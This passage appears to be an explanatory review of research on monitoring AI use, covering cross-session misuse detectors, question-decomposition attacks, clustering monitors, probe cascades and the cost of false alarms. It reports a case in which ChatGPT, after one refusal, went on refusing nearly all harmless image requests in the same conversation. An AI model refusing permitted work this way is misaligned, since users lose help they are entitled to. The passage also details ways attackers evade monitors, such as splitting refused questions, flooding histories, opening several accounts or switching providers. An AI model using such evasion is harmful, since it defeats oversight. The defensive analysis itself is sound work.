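*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of monitors that track each user across conversations. Its benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models can't answer. Existing question sets did not meet both requirements. On one leading set of questions about hazardous knowledge, two Claude models answered more than 99.9 per cent without refusing.

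The researchers ended up with 50 biology questions. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered only 1.3 per cent correctly. When a weak model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's replies, 45 to 51 per cent of the answers were correct, depending on how well the weak model had learned to split questions.

To test detection, Brown and colleagues compared pieces of the refused questions with pieces of questions that models answer freely, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing that someone had split a question. The guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 per prompt, not far above chance. It reached 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model into answering the whole harmful question. Training the guard on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but split requests were still harder to detect than jailbreaks.

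The next step was to judge users instead of prompts. The simplest way is to reread a user's latest prompts, but then enough harmless ones will push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of up to 30 prompts per user:

1. The trained guard scores each new prompt.
2. The buffer keeps the prompts with the highest scores, however old they are.
3. A model reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
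4. If the label is "harmful", the provider denies the user's later requests.

The buffer raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the smaller Llama Guard 3 only from 0.76 to 0.79. The smaller model probably gained less because working out how 30 prompts fit together is harder than scoring them.

Harmless prompts still weakened the buffer. When attackers mixed in many of them, false positives rose significantly for every classifier. To see why, take a hypothetical guard that gives a high score to half of all harmful pieces and 5 per cent of harmless prompts. A user who sends only six harmful pieces has about three high scores out of six, which stands out. If the same six are among 400 prompts, the user has about 23 high scores, while an honest user with 400 prompts has about 20. Honest users' totals would typically vary by four or so, so the count is almost no help in telling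 the two users apart. The model that reads the buffer has to recognise that a few of the prompts belong together.

### Recording what each session produced

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) first measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. They gave nine models the same harmful subtasks in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session each time. The attacks, which concerned phishing and improvised incendiary devices, had an average success rate of 18.7 per cent in one prompt, 26 per cent over several turns and 37.4 per cent in separate sessions. The last increase is informative because only the model's access to earlier subtasks changed, a comparison that DecompBench lacked. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

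Their detector, Magnet, tracks what a user has obtained. It needs a list, written by experts, of the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A capability here means a usable product, such as a document or a piece of code. After each session j, a language model reads what the assistant produced and fills in a row of bits, vⱼ, with a 1 for every listed capability that the session supplied. Magnet combines a user's rows with the logical operation OR:

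V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ.

A bit in the inventory V is 1 if it was 1 in any session. Magnet flags the user when V contains at least a fixed fraction of the capabilities that any one attack requires.

Suppose the "attack" is baking a birthday cake, which takes four capabilities, and the threshold is three-quarters.

| Session | Sponge recipe | Icing recipe | Baking times | Lettering pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
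| Monday: a sponge recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday: help with a tax form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday: the same recipe again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday: icing for biscuits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday: letters for a banner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inventory V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Magnet flags this user on Sunday, once three of the four pieces are present. The tax form and the repeated recipe made no difference, so adding harmless or duplicate sessions doesn't dilute the record. But this user made biscuits and a banner, and may not be planning a cake. The inventory records which pieces are present but not what they were for.

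Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other kept only the 20 messages in the user's history most similar to descriptions of the listed capabilities, then judged them together. The harmless material included real ChatGPT conversations. The counts in the last two columns assume 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, a split that fits the reported percentages.

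| Detector | Precision | Recall per scenario | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 126 | 6 |

Having some record across sessions matters far more than which kind of record it is. Magnet's lead over the compressed history is only five attacks out of 168, which could easily be chance.

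The researchers argue that compression loses evidence when an attacker floods the history. They tested this by copying one session of an attack many times. Before any copying, recall was 59 per cent for the compressed history and 73 per cent for Magnet. With 15 copies, it was 71 per cent for the compressed history and 62 per cent for Magnet, and with 20 copies it was 44 per cent and 66 per cent. The buffer had 20 places, so the copies could fill it. Removing duplicates first would probably fix much of this. Adding ordinary harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three detectors.

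Magnet's bits never switch off, which is a weakness these tests would not reveal. Suppose each honest session has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting any given bit, and an attack needs four specific bits. About 0.3 per cent of honest users would have set at least three of the four after 20 sessions, and about 96 per cent after 500. A provider could let bits expire after some months, but a patient attacker could wait for them to expire between steps.

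Magnet is also limited by its list, which Isak and Dressman compare to the signatures that antivirus programs use. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down into parts, and it may miss a known attack if someone assembles it from different parts. It would have caught the asthma analyst's two-session join only if somebody at the hospital had listed an admissions table and a named register as parts of a privacy breach.

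### Why more history can be worse

A monitor with no list can look for anything that violates an agent's instructions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this approach on the benchmark CSTM-Bench. Its two test sets each have 26 attacks, which span about 24 sessions on average, and 28 harmless histories, half of which resemble attacks. In the first set, every attack has at least one session that looks wrong by itself. For the second set, a language model rewrote such sessions, where possible, until a monitor that checks one session at a time passed them.

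Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in all three arrangements. It read either each session separately, the full log of the user's messages at once, or a memory of the 50 most surprising messages.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms on hard harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
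| 50-message memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor did worse with the full log than with the memory, even though the log contains everything in the memory and more. The logs fit easily within what the model can read at once, with the longest taking up about 15 per cent of that limit. In the second set, the full-log monitor missed six attacks that the single-session monitor caught. Azarafrooz attributes this to a few odd sessions looking like normal noise among dozens of ordinary ones. Extract-and-evaluate, which judges selected quotations from a single trace, may also benefit from leaving out ordinary material.

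These results are preliminary, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as "directional" because the uncertainty around most of them is larger than the differences between monitors. All the histories are synthetic, and the judge and the rewriting model both come from Anthropic. The memory monitor also had its own prompt, which may account for some of its advantage.

### Intent or accumulated capability

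Azarafrooz and the *Magnet* researchers disagree about what a long-term record should track. Azarafrooz would track intent and gives an argument from information theory. An attacker's goal G shapes the prompt P, the prompt leads to actions A, and the actions leave logs L. If each stage depends only on the one before it, then

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L),

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Information about the goal can be lost along the way but never gained, so the prompt is the best place to look for it. The prompt also arrives before any damage.

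Isak and Dressman reply that a user can give any reason for a request in the prompt. The output is harder to disguise, because a phishing page has to work as a phishing page whatever reason the user gave.

The inequality is correct if the assumption holds, but it limits what an ideal reader could infer from the prompt, and real monitors are far from ideal. It also concerns the attacker's goal, while a provider needs to know what the attacker has obtained. A request that the model refuses may reveal the goal perfectly and give the attacker nothing. CSTM-Bench itself offers some evidence against relying on prompts. Rewriting the user's messages made two of the three monitors miss almost half of the attacks they had caught before, even though the rewriting kept details such as file paths and web addresses. The memory monitor lost far fewer, though it also read only the user's messages.

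Magnet's results do not settle whether monitoring prompts or outputs works better. All three detectors used the same list of harmful capabilities, so the experiment compared ways of storing evidence. A direct test would use the same kind of memory on prompts and outputs separately, for the same users.

There is little reason to track only intent or only capability. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping intent as a separate signal alongside capability. Someone who has gathered most of the parts of an attack and has also asked about avoiding detection is a better candidate for review than someone who has done only one of these. Tracking capability also covers harm that nobody intended, as in the asthma report, where the analyst's prompts would show nothing wrong.

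### Several accounts and several companies

All these monitors rely on one identity to link the sessions, so an attacker can also split the record by opening several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take effort to set up, need new payment details and can themselves look unusual, and that providers could make them harder to open. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment cards, devices or internet addresses. An internet address is a crude link, since everyone in a hospital may share one.

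Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do without a shared identity. Their monitor groups similar conversations from all users:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request together with the conversation so far.
2. Software converts the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier ones.
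3. If the request scores high, or its cluster has built up enough suspicion from other sessions, a language model reads it beside the most suspicious earlier conversations and allows or refuses it.

The researchers tested the clustering monitor on attacks they spread over separate accounts and hid among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20 per cent of these attacks. The clustering monitor detected them about 30 per cent earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay for about 99 per cent of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse them across accounts.

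The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew very large, and a real provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The method also depends on the pieces resembling one another. Steps of the same intrusion often do, but a query for hospital admissions and the download of a public register might end up in different clusters. Magnet can connect pieces that have nothing in common, but only if they come from one account and are on its list, so the two methods would probably miss different attacks.

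Neither helps when the attacker goes to another company. In one of Cisco Talos' cases, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work. Even a complete record of that user at the first provider would have shown only the refusals. The user may then be the only one who has the finished attack. Providers can warn one another, as Anthropic did when it shared information about the espionage campaign with industry partners, but one of them has to notice something first.

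### Honest users under suspicion

By the counts above, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of harmless histories. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker of the kind it can detect, it would flag about 480 honest users for every attacker it caught. The 3.6 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only six false alarms.

Security testers would trigger more false alarms than most users because they collect the same tools as attackers, and a record of their capabilities would grow with every job. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support such people. Checking testers' credentials once could help, and it would also address the false claims of permission that Talos often found.

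A system that remembers a suspicious request can also start refusing unrelated ones. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, found a small example of this in ChatGPT in November 2025. After ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark from a photograph, it refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in the same conversations, such as one for a coffee cup on a table. It refused none of 40 in conversations without the watermark request. One person ran the study by hand on one product, and the cause is unknown. Users could avoid the problem by starting a new conversation, but that would not have helped if the system had attached its record of the first request to the account.

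The recorded activity may not even be the account owner's. Talos found signs that some criminals were using compromised company accounts. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to target other organisations. A monitor would have been right to flag that key, but suspicion would have fallen on the company it was stolen from. A provider can suspend a key quickly and still ask its owner what happened before closing the account.

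### What the provider has to keep

Monitoring over months requires a provider to store something about every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The designs vary widely in what they store.

| Design | What it stores | Whose data it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt buffer | Up to 30 prompts in full | One user's |
| CSTM-Bench memory | Up to 50 messages | One history, which may involve several agents |
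| Magnet | One bit for each listed capability | One user's |
| Clustering monitor | Suspicious conversations and a summary of each cluster | All users' |

The prompt buffer stores little text, but it keeps the prompts that look worst. For an honest user, these may well be questions about drugs, an illness or a crime in the family. Someone who stole the buffers would get a short file of sensitive questions for each user.

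Magnet needs far less. With one bit for each of 100 capabilities, a user's inventory fits in 13 bytes and contains none of the user's words. A model still has to read the output of every session once, and the bits are still a judgement about the person. They are also hard to check, because a reviewer who finds that a user has three of four components can't tell whether the monitor misread a biscuit recipe unless the provider has kept the session. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the passage that set each bit, which would let the user dispute the flag without the provider keeping whole conversations.

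The clustering monitor goes furthest, because it compares conversations from unrelated users and can show them to a model side by side. An honest user's request may get closer scrutiny because of what other people wrote.

How much user activity investigators read depends on the number of false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review the activity behind a detection to understand what the user was doing. At the rate calculated above, they would open the histories of about 480 honest users to find one attacker. A second automated check before human review would reduce that number. A higher threshold would too, but it would miss more attacks.

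Records kept for one purpose can also be used for others. Isak and Dressman propose extending Magnet to users who may be in danger themselves, by tracking signs of delusion or crisis that develop over weeks or months, which might allow someone to step in before a user comes to harm. The company would hold a running assessment of its users' mental health, which is more sensitive than a list of the files they have made, and most users would never have asked for it.

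## What does it cost to check every step?

A monitor that checks every step uses computing power, delays the agent, raises false alarms and takes up reviewers' time. A provider can reduce one of these burdens and still find another unmanageable. Halving the computing bill, for example, doesn't help a review team that receives 100,000 false alarms.

### Rereading a growing history

A step check reads each step once, so over a whole run it reads about as much text as a single check of the completed trace. A cumulative check reads the first step, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If each of n steps adds m tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the total is

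m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1)/2.

Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples the reading. The table assumes 500 tokens per step.

| Steps | One read of the completed trace | Cumulative check | Cumulative check with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 7,250 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2,525,000 | 297,500 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 250,250,000 | 25,475,000 |

Caching stores the model's internal results for text it has already processed, so only the new step needs full processing. The last column assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, an invented but plausible price. At 100 steps, caching cuts the cost from about 50 full reads of the trace to six. But the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, and at 1,000 steps it is about 51 full reads even with caching.

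A cache works only while the earlier text stays the same. When Codex replaces a long history with a shorter substitute, a monitor that reads the substitute has to process it from the beginning.

Cunningham and colleagues relied on caching for their exchange classifier, which rereads an answer as it is generated. The classifier still cost 50 per cent more to run than the older pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to read the answers.

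A monitor that reads only the last few steps at each check avoids the problem, since the total amount it reads then grows in proportion to the length of the run. But in the two-piece example, it fails whenever the admissions file is no longer among those steps when the assistant downloads the register.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability a. It passes that step with probability 1 − a and, if its errors are independent, passes all n steps of a harmless run with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

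1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless steps, 63 per cent of harmless 100-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, that share falls to 9.5 per cent. To keep the share to 1 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 independent harmless steps.

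Real errors tend to cluster, which changes the result considerably. In each row below, every run has 100 steps and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of all steps.

| Where the errors fall | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Average false alarms in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, across all runs | 63% | 1.6 |
| In one unusual run in ten, on 10% of its steps | 10% | 10 |
| In one run in 100, on every step | 1% | 100 |

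Cumulative checks are especially likely to repeat a false alarm, because a file that looks suspicious at step 5 is still in the history at step 50. If reviewers receive all the alarms from a run together, the repeats add little work. Developers can also measure the false-positive rate on whole harmless runs, as Schirmer and colleagues do when choosing a threshold, instead of assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

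Clustering also makes repeated checks less useful on harmful runs. Three independent checks that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching an attack would together catch 87.5 per cent of attacks, but a monitor that doesn't recognise a type of attack may miss it all three times.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a provider handles a million runs, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 95 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent per trace.

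| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless runs | 99,990 | 899,910 |

Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Perfect recall would catch only five more harmful runs and leave the false alarms unchanged. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent per trace, roughly a thousandth of its current value.

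Reviewers also find fewer harmful runs when their time is limited. If they could check only 2 per cent of runs, the limit that Pramod and colleagues cite, and picked those 20,000 at random from the alarms, they would find about 19 of the 100 harmful runs, even though the monitor flagged 95. They would find more by starting with the highest scores, provided that harmful runs usually score above the false alarms.

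The work lost to each alarm also depends on whether it ends the run or only sends the agent feedback. When Mou and colleagues put attacks directly into the user's prompt, the GPT-4o agent completed 2.8 per cent of the users' own tasks if alarms ended the run and 18.9 per cent if they only sent feedback.

### A cheap screen and an expensive judge

Most runs don't need a careful reading. In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the screen costs c₁ per case, the judge costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share p of cases, the average cost is

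c₁ + p × c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The screen cost about a third as much as the judge and passed about 10 per cent of traffic to it, so the cascade cost 1/3 + 0.10, or 43 per cent, of what the judge alone would have cost. The screen accounted for 77 per cent of that, so a more selective screen would have saved little more.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. But a newer judge model and better engineering alone cut the cost by a factor of three, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two.

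To reduce computation further, the researchers screened with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, or internal numbers, that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. In their example, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while reading the same token with a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

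A probe makes the first term of the formula almost zero. The final system passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to the judge, so it cost about 0.055 × c₂, compared with 0.43 × c₂ for the first cascade. This eightfold saving matches the reported figure and makes the final system about 40 times cheaper than the single classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic sent to the judge | Production traffic refused |
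|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | No cascade | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | No cascade | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the final system refused 500 queries per million (0.05 per cent), including any refusals that were justified. The rate reported for the original version of these classifiers in 2025 was 0.38 per cent. The two intermediate systems in the table refused even less than the final one, so the probe made the system less expensive to run and more resistant to attacks but did not reduce refusals. The system also screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Keeping false alarms this low would probably be much harder for a monitor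 that covered every kind of harm an agent might do.

Like a monitor that checks every step, a probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not cause a flag. In deployment, they used a running average instead.

When the probe passes a case to the judge, the system combines both scores. The probe and the judge share fewer mistakes than two language models do. On stored attacks, a cascade of this kind stopped more than the judge did reading everything alone, at about a hundredth of the cost.

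A cascade can also reduce false alarms. In the example with a million runs, suppose the screen sends the judge 98 of the 100 harmful runs and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If the judge flags 95 per cent of the harmful runs it reads and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers receive 93 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That is about 11 false alarms for each true one, instead of more than 1,000. The judge would probably make more mistakes in practice, because the screen sends it the harmless runs that look most suspicious. The judge also never reads the two harmful runs that the screen missed.

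### What the Gemini probes miss

Google tested a similar arrangement for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The best probes had error rates comparable to those of a Gemini model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Their cascade accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 per cent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of these differences in error are smaller than their uncertainty, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

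The probes' performance differs greatly between types of prompt, which the average doesn't show. The table compares Flash with three of the 13 probes. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and are mostly ordinary code.

| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
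| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Probe that averages over the whole prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe that uses the highest single-token scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe misses almost every long attack because a short harmful request barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The single-token probe catches all the long attacks, but some harmless token in such a long text nearly always scores high. The probe in the last row avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. It still misses about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash does. In a cascade, Flash can correct those misses only if the probe's score is high enough to send the case on.

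To choose thresholds, the researchers weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. Because attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

These probes read only what the user sends, so they could not have detected that the asthma assistant was about to join the two tables.

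### Faster verdicts on whole traces

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, applied probes to complete agent traces, including the tool calls and results. They first tested whether existing guard models use all the evidence they have, using pairs of traces with identical messages and actions. Only the tool's description made the action unsafe in one trace of each pair. A probe on the guards' internal layers ranked up to 94 per cent of the pairs correctly, so the guards had represented the difference, but their verdicts were no better than chance.

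The researchers then attached a probe to Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which reads the trace without generating any text. The table gives the average F1 over six benchmarks, with the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally.

| Detector | Trained on other traces from the same benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe that combines several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
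| AgentDoG, the best existing guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |

The researchers used AgentDoG as released, so only the probes' training changed between the columns. Most of the probes' lead disappeared on unfamiliar benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the simple probe scored 58.3 there, below AgentDoG. A company that wants the higher scores would probably have to label traces from its own agents.

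Jiao and Anderson's probe also saves less computation than Anthropic's and Google's because it needs its own model to read the trace, while the other probes reuse work that the guarded model has already done. The researchers expect to save a further 39 per cent of that model's computation by stopping at layer 22 of 36, which lowers the better probe's score only from 86.2 to 85.3.

Compressing a trace doesn't always reduce how much a monitor has to read. In *Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to condense a trace into 16 vectors that represent the evidence of risk. A second model then reads those vectors together with the full original trace, because the vectors alone would leave out important details. The monitor therefore does more work than one that only reads the trace. It took 183 milliseconds per verdict,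 compared with 155 for an ordinary fine-tuned guard, and used about twice as much memory.

The extra work improves accuracy by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points over the fine-tuned guard, depending on the model and benchmark. When the researchers increased the context to more than 8,000 words, the method's score fell only from about 79 to 76 per cent, while the score of MAGE, a competing monitor that keeps a short text memory instead, fell from 78 to 55. But the monitor can still miss serious violations when it uses the compressed evidence. In one case, it classified a run as safe even though the agent had looked up patients with Huntington's disease and emailed their details to a doctor without checking that it had permission.

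### Checking some steps less closely

A provider can also check riskier actions in more depth. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with input filters, limits on tools and the ability to undo changes. Fixed rules first give each tool call a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the tool and its arguments. Deleting a database, for example, scores 0.95. The software allows calls below 0.3, blocks those at 0.7 or above, and sends the rest to a language model. If that model is uncertain, a further query checks whether the call came from the user's request or from planted text.

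Lin and colleagues describe the overhead of the rules as negligible, which is plausible for a few lines of ordinary code. They also give the model at most 500 characters of context about the task and the agent's last five steps, so the check takes little compute even on long runs, but the model doesn't see older evidence.

The savings also shrink during an attack, because every later call goes to the language model once more than 30 per cent of the last 20 actions trigger a violation. This precaution is sensible, but an attacker could exploit it to increase the provider's costs.

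With a single agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2 to 28.7 per cent of tasks and barely changed how often the agent produced a meaningful response. When a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, meaningful responses fell from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to blocked unsafe actions. That can't be the full explanation, because properly refusing an unsafe task also counts as a meaningful response.

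They also cite Spider-Sense, in which the agent runs resource-intensive checks only when it detects a risk. This adds only 8.3 per cent to the running time, but it depends on the agent detecting the problem, and the asthma assistant did not detect one.

Random sampling reduces every burden of monitoring in proportion, but also the number of harmful runs the monitor catches. If the provider in the earlier example checked 5 per cent of its million runs, it would have about 5,000 false alarms and catch about five of the 100 harmful runs. Sampling works better against repeated misuse. A user with 20 harmful runs would have about a 62 per cent chance of being caught at least once, though possibly only after most of the damage was done. A random sample also lets the provider estimate how common misuse is, which it can't do from cases selected because they look suspicious.

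Checking only irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a backup, preserves more of the protection. Suppose steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of a 100-step run are irreversible. Without caching, a monitor that reads the full history at each check processes 150,000 tokens if it checks only those steps, compared with 2,525,000 if it checks every step. If each check has a 1 per cent false-positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless run falls from 63 to about 5 per cent.

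It is hard to decide which actions are irreversible. If an analyst joins two local tables and reads the names in the result, deleting the joined table doesn't make them forget the names. A list of irreversible tools would cover emailing the table but would probably miss the join, because its result can be deleted.

### How long the agent waits

Checking a step delays the agent only if the agent has to wait for the result. The two sets of measurements below used different traces, and possibly different hardware, so only times from the same study are comparable.

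| Monitor | Time per verdict | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 40 ms | Jiao and Anderson |
| AgentDoG, which writes a two-token label | 53 ms | Jiao and Anderson |
| Qwen3Guard, which writes about 13 tokens | 215 ms | Jiao and Anderson |
| Fine-tuned guard | 155 ms | Hong and colleagues |
| MAGE, with a text memory | 167 ms | Hong and colleagues |
| Guard with compressed evidence | 183 ms | Hong and colleagues |
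| AgentAuditor, which looks up safety guidelines | 423 ms | Hong and colleagues |

Qwen3Guard takes four times as long as AgentDoG, mainly because it writes a longer verdict and a model generates text one token at a time. Monitors that reason at length before deciding are slower still. Mou and colleagues consider two such systems, ShieldAgent and AGrail, too slow to check every tool call, but they regard the delay from their own guard's feedback as acceptable.

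If every check took as long as these checks of complete traces, 100 checks would add four seconds to a run with the probe and about 22 seconds with Qwen3Guard. Users would notice that delay in a chat, but it would be minor for an agent that runs for an hour.

Waiting for human reviewers takes much longer than running the monitor. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per step, a harmless 100-step run has one false alarm on average. If the agent waits ten minutes for a reviewer after each alarm, such a run loses ten minutes on average, about 27 times the delay from Qwen3Guard's checks. Reducing false alarms would therefore usually speed up the agent more than a faster monitor would.
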